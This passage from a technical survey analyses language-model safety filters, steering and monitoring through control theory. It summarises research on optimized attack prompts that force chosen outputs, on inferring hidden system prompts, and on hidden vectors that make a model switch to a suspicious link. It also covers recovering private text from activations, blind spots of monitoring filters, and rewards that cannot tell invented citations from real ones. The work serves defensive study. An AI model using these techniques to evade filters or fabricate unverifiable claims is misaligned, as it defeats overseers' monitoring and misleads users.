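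Suppose ten fixed tokens all have a score of 0, so that $g = 10$. Let prompt tokens also have a score of 0 and values of length up to 2, and let $y_\perp$ have length 1. The right-hand side is then $0.2k$, so at least five prompt tokens are necessary. With 1,000 fixed tokens, at least 500 prompt tokens are necessary. If a prompt token's score can instead be as high as 10, then $e^\alpha$ is about 22,000, and the bound no longer rules out one prompt token being enough, even with 1,000 fixed tokens. The bound may exclude very little for layers with large weights.

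Bhargava and colleagues ran their experiments on whole models, namely Falcon-7B, Falcon-40B and Llama-7B. They took passages of 8 to 32 tokens from Wikipedia and searched for a prompt of up to ten tokens that, when placed before the passage, would make the model output a chosen token next. For prompts of four tokens or more, they used greedy coordinate gradient, an algorithm other researchers had developed to find attack prompts.

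| Chosen next token | Share of cases in which the search found a prompt |
|---|---|
| The one that actually follows in the passage | At least 97% |
| One of the 75 that the model considers likeliest | At least 85% |
| One drawn evenly from the whole likelihood ranking | 46% (Falcon-7B) |

The 97% comes from the easiest test, because a model often already favors the correct token. The 46% is more surprising. When the search succeeded, the prompt length needed hardly depended on how unlikely the token had been, and four prompt tokens or fewer were enough for some of the least likely tokens. All these figures are lower bounds, because a failed search doesn't prove no prompt exists. They also cover only one output token, and Bhargava and colleagues leave longer outputs to later work.

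### Input or initial condition

Pakniyat criticizes Bhargava and colleagues' analysis of prompting for treating the control input sometimes as an added token and sometimes as part of the initial text. In the system's definition, control tokens go at the end of the string, but in the experiments, the prompt goes before the passage, which is supposed to be the initial state.

In the three-token model, appending "a" to "a b c" gives $h = 1.25$, while prepending it gives $h = 0.25$. Appending a token only adds entries to the cache, whereas prepending one changes every later token's entries above the first layer, because those tokens attend to it.

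Bhargava and colleagues call the choice between the two placements a design decision. In their survey, Nosrati and colleagues describe control tokens as both initializing the trajectory and shaping it. Either role can be useful, but a safety filter that acts during generation can only append tokens. The 97% figure therefore measures how well someone can choose a starting point for a known passage, and a filter correcting text already under way may have less influence.

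### Estimating reachable sets from samples

In *GenCtrl*, Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026) use random sampling instead of searching for a special prompt. One time step is a turn of dialogue, the input is the user's message, and the output is a measured property of the reply, such as its formality. They call the latest reply the state, but in their equation the next reply depends on all earlier replies and messages, so, strictly, the state is the whole dialogue. This doesn't affect their estimates, because they run every dialogue from its beginning.

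The method divides the range of the output into $N$ bins and runs $m$ dialogues from the same opening with randomly chosen requests. If a random dialogue ends in a given bin with probability at least $p$, the chance that all $m$ dialogues miss it is at most $(1-p)^m$. To find every such bin with confidence $1-\delta$, it is enough to run at least $N$ dialogues and

$$m \ge \frac{\ln(\delta/N)}{\ln(1-p)}.$$

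With ten bins and 5% for both $p$ and $\delta$, this comes to 104 dialogues. The formula requires no knowledge of the model.

A value is controllable if a large share of openings, at least $1-\alpha$, can reach it. The method estimates the controllable set by repeating the procedure for $k$ openings and keeping the values that all of them reached. A second bound gives the necessary number of openings:

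$$k \ge \frac{\ln(\epsilon\,\delta_C)}{\ln(1-\alpha)},$$

where $\epsilon$ limits how much the estimate may wrongly include and $\delta_C$ is the chance of exceeding that limit. For $\alpha = 0.1$ and 5% for the other two, $k$ is 57. The chances of error add up over the openings, so each one needs more dialogues than before. With 180 per opening, or 10,260 in all, the overall confidence is about 90%.

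In the main experiment, a user asks for a story with a formality between 0 and 1 and, over five turns, tells the model whether the last story was too formal or too informal. Without examples in the request, none of three models with 3 or 4 billion parameters was fully controllable. With five examples, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B became fully controllable by the fifth turn, but SmolLM3-3B did not. The models often overshot, even though the feedback included the requested and measured formality.

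Results varied widely by task. Gemma3-4B was nearly perfect at producing odd or even numbers and strings of a given length, but image generators were poor at placing an object in a given part of the picture. Cheng and colleagues conclude that models are "seldom controllable on simple tasks". This finding may not apply to the largest current models, because controllability rose with size and the largest language model tested had 14 billion parameters.

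A model can also be controllable in this sense without doing what the user asks, because controllability requires only that some request lead to each value, possibly a request for a different value. On formality, the 14-billion-parameter model missed the requested value by about 0.25 on average, while random stories would miss by 0.33. A filter requires knowing which input produces the desired output, not only that one exists.

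The results of Cheng and colleagues are compatible with those of Bhargava and colleagues, who often made very unlikely tokens the model's first choice. An empty bin in the sampling method means only that ordinary requests rarely reach it, and a random sample would almost never include a ten-token string of gibberish found by an optimizer. Sampling can therefore show whether a designer's usual prompts are strong enough to keep a model in a safe set, but not whether an attacker is unable to drive it out. The guarantees also apply only to the chosen requests, measurement and openings.

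### The energy of edits across layers

When each layer is a time step and activation edits may point in any direction at every layer, as in A-LQR, an edit after the last layer can reach any target vector. Targets differ in how large the edits must be.

For small deviations, each layer acts as a matrix, and the effect of all edits on the final vector is a sum, $\sum_k G_k u_k$. The matrix $G_k$ describes what the layers after edit $k$ do to it. The controllability Gramian combines these effects:

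$$W = \sum_k G_k G_k^\top, \qquad E_{\min} = d^\top W^{-1} d.$$

$E_{\min}$ is the smallest sum of squared edit sizes needed to shift the final vector by $d$. The larger $W$ is in a direction, the easier that direction is to control.

Suppose the vector has two coordinates and passes through three layers. Each layer doubles deviations in one coordinate and halves them in the other. We edit the vector after each one.

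| Coordinate | Final effect of a unit edit after layers 1, 2 and 3 | Gramian | Least energy for a shift of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubled | 4, 2, 1 | 21 | 0.05 |
| Halved | 0.25, 0.5, 1 | 1.31 | 0.76 |

The second shift takes 16 times as much energy as the first, although both would require an energy of 1 if only the last edit were available. Early edits help only in directions that the later layers preserve or amplify. Few directions persist from the first layer to the last, as Fernando and Guitchounts found, so the earliest edits can reduce the energy needed in only a few directions.

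Nettasinghe and Joseph use a simpler version of this calculation to plan their edits. They fix the direction of the edit at each layer and want to shift one number, the strength of a concept at the last layer, by $\Delta$. If a unit edit at layer $k$ shifts that strength by $g_k$, the lowest-energy schedule makes the edit at each layer $k$ proportional to $g_k$ and uses energy $\Delta^2/\sum_k g_k^2$.

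One can also compute the Gramian over the token sequence if the model has a fixed-size memory. *Controllability Analysis of State Space-based Language Model* (2025) develops a measure of this kind for Mamba, a state-space model, to estimate how strongly each token influences its memory.

Training changes how much energy control requires. In *A Control-Theoretic Account of Cognitive Effort in Language Models*, Garg fitted linear maps between layers at four stages: the base model, after training on example answers, after training on preferences, and after reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. The minimum energy rose at every stage, and there were fewer directions in which a small amount of energy could move the state. These directions also rotated, so an edit that took little energy in the base model may take much more in the final one.

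Post-training usually includes safety training, so higher energy could hinder both attackers and filters that edit activations. But energy depends on scale. If training doubles the length of a model's vectors, the same relative shift takes four times the energy without being harder in any useful sense. Garg also found that conversational prompts required more energy than mathematical ones, so energy doesn't track how difficult people find a task. It measures the effort of moving a vector, not of changing the text.

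### Writing to the cache

A designer who can overwrite the whole cache can reproduce the effect of any text at the start of the context. In *Knowledge Packs*, Pustovit (2026) computed the caches of reference passages in advance and loaded them in place of the text. On 700 questions, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B gave exactly the same answers as when they read the passages in the prompt. The designer can also create caches that no text would produce.

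Belitsky, Kopiczko and colleagues (2025), in *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs*, edit much less. They want small models to reason step by step. They collect pairs of prompts that contain the same solved examples, with the reasoning written out in one and only the final answers in the other. At every layer, they average the differences between the last token's keys and values, which gives two vectors, $S^k$ and $S^v$. After the model has read a new prompt, they change one token's entries once,

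$$K^* = K + c^k S^k, \qquad V^* = V + c^v S^v,$$

and let generation run without further edits.

The paper's main argument for editing stored entries is that the edits do not compound through the layers. An activation edit at one layer passes through all the later ones, which may have edits of their own. If each of ten layers increases any existing deviation by 10% and we add 1 to the activation after each layer, the final deviation is 15.9. Stored entries no longer pass through any layers, so adding 1 to an entry at each of ten layers changes each entry by exactly 1.

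This protects only the edited entries. The next token still reads an altered value at every layer, and these influences add up in its residual stream. The method therefore avoids one kind of amplification, but not all.

Belitsky and colleagues tested six models with up to 8 billion parameters on four reasoning benchmarks. With greedy decoding, cache steering improved accuracy over the unedited model in 20 of the 24 cases and beat ordinary activation steering in 19. On science questions, Llama-3.2-3B rose from 74.3% to 79.3%. On school mathematics, the gains were all below one point, and two models got slightly worse. Appending "Let's think step by step" to the prompt worked about as well overall as cache steering, which beat it in 13 of the 24 cases.

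The edit had a clearer effect on the form of the answers. With it, Llama-3.2-1B wrote 291 tokens on average, compared with 122 without it and 162 with the extra sentence in the prompt. Llama-3.1-70B gained 4.6 points on graduate-level science questions, the same as with the prompt, and 7.4 points on mathematics problems, where the prompt lowered its score. A single edit also adds almost no time to generation, which took about 10 milliseconds per token, compared with 15 for activation steering.

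### Keys and values

Editing keys and editing values have different effects. Pustovit tried to make models write more defensive code, with more checks and error handling, by adding the difference between the caches of good and bad examples. Only 27% of the outputs were still valid code when he changed both keys and values, but all of them were when he changed only the values. Changing only the values also raised the average score for defensive code, on a scale from 0 to 9, from 0.60 to 1.93 on Qwen3-8B and from 1.47 to 2.47 on Llama-3.1-8B.

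Value edits have limits too. Describing the desired style in the prompt gave scores of 3.67 and 3.80. Increasing the edit strength on Qwen3-8B by another half left only 20% of the outputs valid. On factual questions, weak edits left accuracy at about 73%, but edits at the strength that worked best for code reduced it to 40.5%. On Qwen3-8B, editing the middle third of the layers had the full effect, while editing the last third had almost none.

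Pustovit attributes the damage from key edits to the fact that keys, unlike values, are rotated by an amount that depends on their position. Adding keys from different positions mixes vectors that have been rotated by different amounts. This can't be the whole explanation, because keys from the same position have been rotated by the same amount and can be added safely. Belitsky and colleagues also edit keys without breaking the text. Their best settings for Llama-3.2-1B were 0.3 for keys and 6 for values.

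The softmax may be a simpler reason why keys tolerate only small changes. Changing a value shifts attention's output in proportion to that entry's attention weight, while changing a key alters the entry's score, which the softmax exponentiates. If 100 entries have equal scores, each gets 1% of the attention. Raising one score by 5 gives that entry 60% and reduces the attention on every other entry.

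Ordinary activation steering also seems to work mainly through values. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026) examines steering vectors that make models refuse or comply. Holding the attention weights at their unsteered levels had little effect on the steering, but removing the steering vector's influence on the values changed the average success rate of attacks by at least 45%. The Cache Processor of Oomerjee and colleagues likewise learned to change values much more than keys.

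### How long an edit lasts

In the three-token model, an edit to the output $h$ does not change the cache, so if "a" follows "a b c", the next $h$ is 1.25 with or without the edit.

Adding $\delta$ to the stored value of "c" has a lasting effect. If "a" comes next, $h$ is

$$1 + \frac{1 - 1 + \delta + 1}{4} = 1.25 + \frac{\delta}{4}.$$

One token later the shift is $\delta/5$, then $\delta/6$, and so on. It never disappears, but each new token dilutes it.

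This dilution matters for a filter that has to keep $h$ at or below 1.3. After the one-token text "c", appending "a" would give 1.5. The filter can allow the "a" if it first lowers the stored value of "c" by 0.4. If the model then writes "a" again, the total correction has to be 1.1, and each further "a" adds 0.7 to that total. A filter that can change the cache by at most 0.5 per token therefore fails at the second "a". Whether a cache edit is large enough depends on what the model writes afterwards.

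In a model with several layers, an edit below the last one does enter the cache, through the keys and values of the layers above it. The two-layer version of the small model shows how long such an edit lasts. Its second layer stores each $h$, and we let it output the newest $h$ plus the mean of all stored ones. The table shows how much the second layer's output changes, per unit of $\delta$, if the later tokens stay the same:

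| Edit after "a b c" | Token 4 | Token 5 | Token 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second layer's output for "c" | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First layer's output for "c" | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.17 |
| First layer's stored value for "c" | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.27 |

The edit in the bottom row fades most slowly because it changes the first layer's output for every later token, and the second layer stores each of these changes.

Attention in a real model weights entries unequally, so an edited entry may get a lot of attention or hardly any. *AnyEdit++* (2026) measured how sensitive the last token's final vector in Llama-3.1-8B is to small changes elsewhere. Sensitivity was about the same at every layer of the last token's own column, but attention limited the effect of changes at other tokens. However, the experiment measured only the change in the final vector's length, which normalization removes before the model computes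 the logits.

*VERS* (2026) tests the effect of the cache more directly. The method steers reasoning models at paragraph breaks so that they express less doubt. The experiment runs the same finished answer through the model with and without the steering edits and compares the token probabilities. The probabilities changed strongly right after an edited break, but very little for the other 99% of tokens, which the edits could affect only through the cache. The steering still worked as well at the end of long answers as at the beginning, because the method repeats it at every break.

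The cached effect was much larger in the experiment by Pearson-Vogel and colleagues. They edited two whole messages rather than isolated positions, then asked about the edit, which made the model more likely to attend to the changed entries. The results of cache steering fall in between but are harder to interpret, because once the edit has made a model begin with "Step 1", the rest of the answer may follow from those words even if the edited entry no longer matters.

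Filters that read only the layer they edit, as BRT-Align and BarrierSteer do at layer 20, can't detect how their earlier edits are still affecting the text. Each edit changes what the layers above store, but if the tokens stay the same, it doesn't change any later vector at layer 20. Likewise, in the two-layer model, adding $\delta$ to the first layer's output for "c" shifts the second layer's later outputs but leaves every later $h$ unchanged.

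## What can be observed under each choice

A model's provider can detect the lingering effect of an edit by reading the cache, but a filter that reads only layer 20 can't, nor can a user who sees only text. These three observers can infer different things about the candidate states.

### Reconstructing the token window

In *Observability of Latent States in Generative AI Models*, Liu, Soatto and colleagues (2025) analyze what a user can learn from text when the state is the window of the last $c$ tokens. They titled the first version *Meanings and Feelings of Large Language Models* (2024) after their partly joking question about whether language models have feelings, but the theorems don't depend on the answer.

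At each step, every token in the window moves one place and the oldest drops out:

$$x_1(t+1) = x_2(t),\ \dots,\ x_{c-1}(t+1) = x_c(t), \qquad x_c(t+1) = \text{the new token}.$$

Engineers call such a memory a shift register. Liu and colleagues ask whether it is observable and whether it is reconstructible. It is observable, in their strict sense, if an observer can work out the initial window, before the model wrote anything, and reconstructible if the observer can work out the current window.

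Suppose the window holds three tokens and the observer doesn't know the prompt:

| Output so far | What the observer knows of the window |
|---|---|
| None | ? ? ? |
| a | ? ? a |
| a b | ? a b |
| a b a | a b a |

After three tokens, the observer knows the whole current window. The prompt may remain unknown, because it has left the window and several prompts could have led to the same output. Theorem 1 states this for any window length $c$. After $t$ steps the observer can reconstruct the last $t$ entries, and after $c$ steps the full window. The theorem assumes deterministic decoding, but the argument also works for sampled text, since the observer sees the sampled tokens.

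An observer who also knows the prompt knows the state from the start. This is true of a user who typed everything the model has read, so a model with no hidden prompt is transparent to that user in this sense. The user still needs the weights to compute the activations.

The theorem is of little practical use to an observer who doesn't know the prompt. GPT-2-small would have to generate 1,024 tokens before the observer knew the whole window, and current models have far longer windows that most conversations never fill.

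The result also depends on taking tokens as the state. If the state is the cache instead, and the provider may have edited activations, knowing every token is not enough to determine the state, because the same text can go with different caches, as Pearson-Vogel and colleagues showed. Liu and colleagues prove a related result by constructing a model that feeds continuous vectors back to itself in place of tokens. Its vectors change while the displayed token stays the same forever, so the text gives no information about them. The proof shows that such models can exist, but it doesn't show that training produces them.

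### Hidden system prompts

Many services place instructions, called a system prompt, before the user's text and don't show them to the user. The three-token model, whose tokens a, b and c count as 1, −1 and 0, shows the effect. Let it again score them as $h$, $-h$ and 0, where $h$ is its hidden state, and always write the one with the highest score. The provider puts one hidden token first, and the user then types "a":

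| Hidden token | $h$ after the prompt | One token later | Two tokens later | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 2 | 2 | 2 | a a a … |
| c | 1.5 | 1.67 | 1.75 | a a a … |
| b | 1 | 1.33 | 1.5 | a a a … |

The three internal trajectories differ, but the text is the same however long the user waits. If the safe set is $h \le 1.3$, the user can't tell whether the model was inside it after the prompt.

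With a different prompt, one output token is enough to identify the hidden token. If the user types "c", $h$ is 0.5, 0 or −0.5, and the model writes a, c or b respectively, assuming that it breaks ties in favor of c.

Liu and colleagues study four kinds of hidden prompt, each occupying a single position:

- a real token that never changes
- a constant vector that matches no token, made by averaging ten random ones
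- a one-step memory, which after each output token becomes a weighted average of the $m$ tokens that the model had considered likeliest
- a longer memory, which averages the previous hidden vector with the new one.

In the first two cases, the user doesn't know the hidden vector. In the memory cases, the user knows the starting vector but not $m$, which lies between 1 and 20.

They ran GPT-2 and LLaMA-2-7B with greedy decoding on sentences from film reviews and observed up to 100 output tokens. For the first kind, they tried 100 hidden tokens. The table gives the largest share of hidden settings that produced exactly the same text:

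| Hidden prompt | GPT-2 | LLaMA-2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Real token | 35% | 20% |
| Averaged vector | 70% | 15% |
| One-step memory | 80% | 30% |

The longer memory was not observable either. In these experiments, each hidden prompt had its own internal trajectory, so a provider can choose among trajectories that the user can't tell apart.

These are early results for old models, and some of the ambiguity probably comes from GPT-2's tendency to repeat itself. For one prompt, every $m$ from 3 to 19 made it repeat "I am not sure if they can". A realistic system prompt is much longer than one token and usually contains instructions, so it should leave more evidence in the output, but there are also many more possible prompts to distinguish. With greedy decoding, $\tau$ output tokens can distinguish at most $V^\tau$ prompts, where $V$ is the size of the vocabulary, so identifying an arbitrary 500-token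 system prompt takes at least 500 tokens of output.

Liu and colleagues also searched for the user prompt that would best separate the hidden tokens. With 1,000 hidden tokens in GPT-2, their optimized prompt cut the largest indistinguishable group to 1%, while handwritten prompts such as "Print the first token:" left a far larger group. However, the optimized prompt consists of continuous vectors, so a user who can only type text can't send it.

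But such a user can send many different queries. *An Invariant Latent Space Perspective on Language Model Inversion* (2025) considers an attacker who combines the outputs of many such queries to infer a web service's system prompt. Repeating a single query can also help if the service samples its tokens. In the three-token model, the next token after the prompt "a" is another "a" 87%, 79% or 67% of the time, depending on whether the hidden token is a, c or b. If the interface reports token probabilities, one query is enough to identify the hidden token.

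However, a harmless beginning to the output doesn't identify the state. Liu and colleagues optimized hidden vectors that make a model reproduce its normal answer for a while and then switch to text the researchers chose. In one example, LLaMA-2-7B began its usual explanation of what language models are, then directed the reader to a suspicious link. Finding such a vector took less than ten minutes on consumer graphics cards and required no change to the weights.

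### Errors that leave no trace in the text

*Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (Mason and Anand, 2026) studies a supervisor who sees only a model's answers and lacks the resources to check every claim. If checking a citation takes too many resources, a real citation and a plausible invented one look the same to the supervisor and earn the same reward. Training on those rewards therefore can't teach the model to give real citations and withhold invented ones. This result follows almost directly from the assumptions, so its practical importance depends on how often checking takes too many resources.

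When models from four families were asked how confident they were, a correct answer had only a 28% to 36% chance of receiving higher stated confidence than a fabricated one, where guessing would give 50%. Token entropy, which measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens, ranked such pairs correctly about 76% of the time. Combinations of text features never exceeded 70%. But entropy misleads on citations, because it was lower, indicating more certainty, for invented citations than for real ones.

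Reading activations adds less to these probabilities than the raw correlations suggest. In *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers*, Carmichael (2026) trained linear probes on middle-layer vectors to predict how badly the model would predict the next token. Carmichael uses "observability" to mean what a linear probe can read, not whether an observer can recover the state. In GPT-2, the correlation between probe and error was 0.51, but it fell to 0.29 after controlling for the highest token probability and the vector's length. Across 14 models, these controls removed 60% of the correlation on average.

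In some models, almost no signal remained at any measured layer. The 1-billion-parameter Llama kept a usable signal, but the 3- and 8-billion-parameter models did not. In the Pythia family, whose models share a training recipe, three runs with 24 layers and 16 attention heads ended with a correlation of about 0.10, while six other configurations ended with 0.21 to 0.38. Checkpoints from one of the three weaker runs show that the signal formed early in training and then disappeared. In models that kept the signal, a probe that flagged 20% of answers caught about one in eight of the confident errors that monitoring the probabilities missed.

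These probes predict errors, not harm, so their figures don't carry over directly to safety filters. The figures do show that a filter's designer can't assume a useful signal will be readable at some layer. A weak probe result also doesn't prove that the model lacks the information, since attention may retrieve it later from other positions.

### One reading or all of them

BRT-Align bases its decision on the newest vector alone, and BarrierSteer uses the newest two. A filter that kept all its readings could do better because earlier readings can add information, just as a second position reading lets us work out a car's velocity.

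In the three-token model, $h$ is 0 after both "a b c" and "c", so one reading doesn't show whether "a" may come next. But the full sequences of readings are 2, −1, 0 and just 0. With $S_{n-1}$ for the sum of the earlier tokens, a filter can recover token $n$ from its reading:

$$x_n = \frac{n\,h_n - S_{n-1}}{n+1}.$$

For the first sequence, this gives 1, −1 and 0, or "a b c". The filter then has the sum and the count, which together form a state, so it can correctly allow or block "a". The state is observable from the history of $h$, even though $h$ itself is not a state.

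However, the filter must process the text from the start of the prompt. If it starts after the prompt and the model writes only c's, $h$ stays at 0 in both cases. The difference first appears when the model writes "a", and by then it is too late to block it.

Słowikowski and Majewski measured how hard it is to recover text from a real model's activations at every position. Their concern is privacy, because some systems run the first layers on a user's device and send only activations to a server, on the assumption that nobody can turn these back into text. The attacker in their experiments knows the weights of GPT-2-small and has the last-layer vectors at all positions of a ten-token text.

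The attack works from left to right. For each position, it starts with a trial embedding and adjusts it by gradient descent until the model's output vector is close to the target. It then takes the $C$ tokens whose embeddings lie nearest and runs the model on each in turn until one reproduces the target. If none does, it settles for the nearest. More gradient steps and more candidates raised the share of web texts that it recovered without a single error:

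| Gradient steps, at most | Candidates $C$ | Texts tested | Recovered exactly | Seconds per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 100 | 100 | 35% | 9.7 |
| 1,000 | 2,000 | 450 | 66.9% | 15.4 |
| 2,000 | 10,000 | 200 | 97.5% | 27.5 |

The fastest setting recovered only 10% of texts from Wikipedia. Of the 542 wrong tokens in the middle setting, 417 began a word. Names, technical terms and digits were easier to recover, which is bad for privacy because they tend to be the sensitive parts.

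SipIt, which tests real tokens throughout its search, took only 0.65 seconds per token in a direct comparison. The slower method has the advantage that its errors are easy to detect. If all recovered tokens are right, the model reproduces the target vectors almost perfectly. One wrong token raises the total mismatch by about ten orders of magnitude by the end of the text, so an attacker can tell whether the recovery worked without knowing the original text.

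Recovery is thus practical for short texts and a small model, at least for someone with the weights and the vectors at every position. Recovery from a single vector is still only theoretically possible. A provider already has the text, so it gains nothing from inverting vectors. The experiments also do not show that a small network reading one vector, as a filter does, could extract the same information.

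### What the cache leaves out

A provider can also read the cache, but a layer's keys and values aren't enough to fully recover the residual-stream vector they came from. GPT-2 normalizes the vector before computing them, so by Pakniyat's result its mean and length are lost, as they are before the logits. For example, (1, 2, 3) and (15, 25, 35) both become (−1.22, 0, 1.22), so they produce the same keys and values. Many newer models use a simpler normalization that removes only the length, as Qasim and colleagues point out.

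This matters for filters such as LiSeCo, which compares a weighted sum of the vector's numbers with a threshold. Doubling the vector doubles the sum, which can push it over the threshold without changing that layer's cache entries.

The length can still affect higher layers, because the residual stream passes on the vector without normalizing it. If a layer adds (3, 0, 0) to both example vectors, they no longer have the same normalized form. It may therefore be possible to recover the length from the whole cache, though not from the entries at one layer.

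In some models, a layer's cache entries lose more than the length of the vector they are computed from. According to the sizes that Qasim and colleagues give for Gemma 3-4B, a layer caches 2,048 numbers per token, computed from a normalized vector of 2,560 numbers. That vector can therefore change in at least 512 independent directions without affecting the layer's entries.

The provider can still know the state, since the whole cache is in memory, but reading it quickly is an engineering problem. *Enabling Performant and Flexible Model-Internal Observability for LLM Inference* (2026) presents DMI-Lib, a system for exporting internal vectors from running models, and argues that prompts and outputs alone no longer capture the signs of risk.

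The harder problem is deciding which function of the cache indicates danger. In Llama 3.1 8B, the cache holds about 65,000 numbers per token, or 650 million after 10,000 tokens. A filter can't compute the risk of harm exactly from these numbers, so it has to learn an approximation from labeled examples. BarrierSteer's examples came from only 320 harmful requests. With so few examples and so many inputs, a classifier can easily learn accidental patterns. Reading one vector instead of the whole cache discards information but gives the classifier far fewer inputs.

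### When a filter's sensors miss the danger

In robotics, experimenters can add or remove a sensor to measure how missing information affects performance. Kim and colleagues, whose robot misjudged spills from an opaque bottle, also gave a robot the task of holding a pan of wax over a hotplate and lifting it before the wax passed 72 °C. The robot succeeded in all 20 trials with an ordinary camera and an infrared one, but failed in 85% of trials with the ordinary camera alone.

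This would have been hard to predict from a simple classifier's accuracy. The classifier recognized overheating with 87% accuracy from ordinary images and 97% from infrared ones. Most images were safe, so a classifier could score well by rarely predicting danger. When the safe and unsafe classes counted equally, the scores were 63% for ordinary images and 98% for infrared ones. Kim and colleagues also estimated that an ordinary image removes 22% of the uncertainty about safety, and an infrared image 80%. Karnik and Bansal avoid the problem of unequal class sizes by reporting BRT-Align's accuracy separately for safe and unsafe text.

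Kim and colleagues then used the infrared camera only during training, when the world model learned to predict infrared images from ordinary ones. Using only the ordinary camera, the resulting filter lifted the pan in all 20 trials, but it tended to act earlier than the filter with both cameras and at more variable temperatures. It had apparently learned that lifting the pan prevents overheating, but it still couldn't determine the wax's temperature. Similarly, one could train a filter that reads one layer of a language model, with the training task of predicting quantities computed from the whole cache.

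For the bottle, they made the filter more cautious instead. Using 50 recorded spills, they chose the highest predicted risk at which the robot may still pour, aiming to let through about 12% of spills. This limit was 2% for the filter with only a camera and 24% for the one that also had a touch sensor. With either filter, the robot then spilled rice in 14% of trials with a full bottle. When the bottle was empty and pouring was harmless, the filter with the touch sensor allowed pouring in 60% of trials, and the camera-only filter allowed it in 18%.
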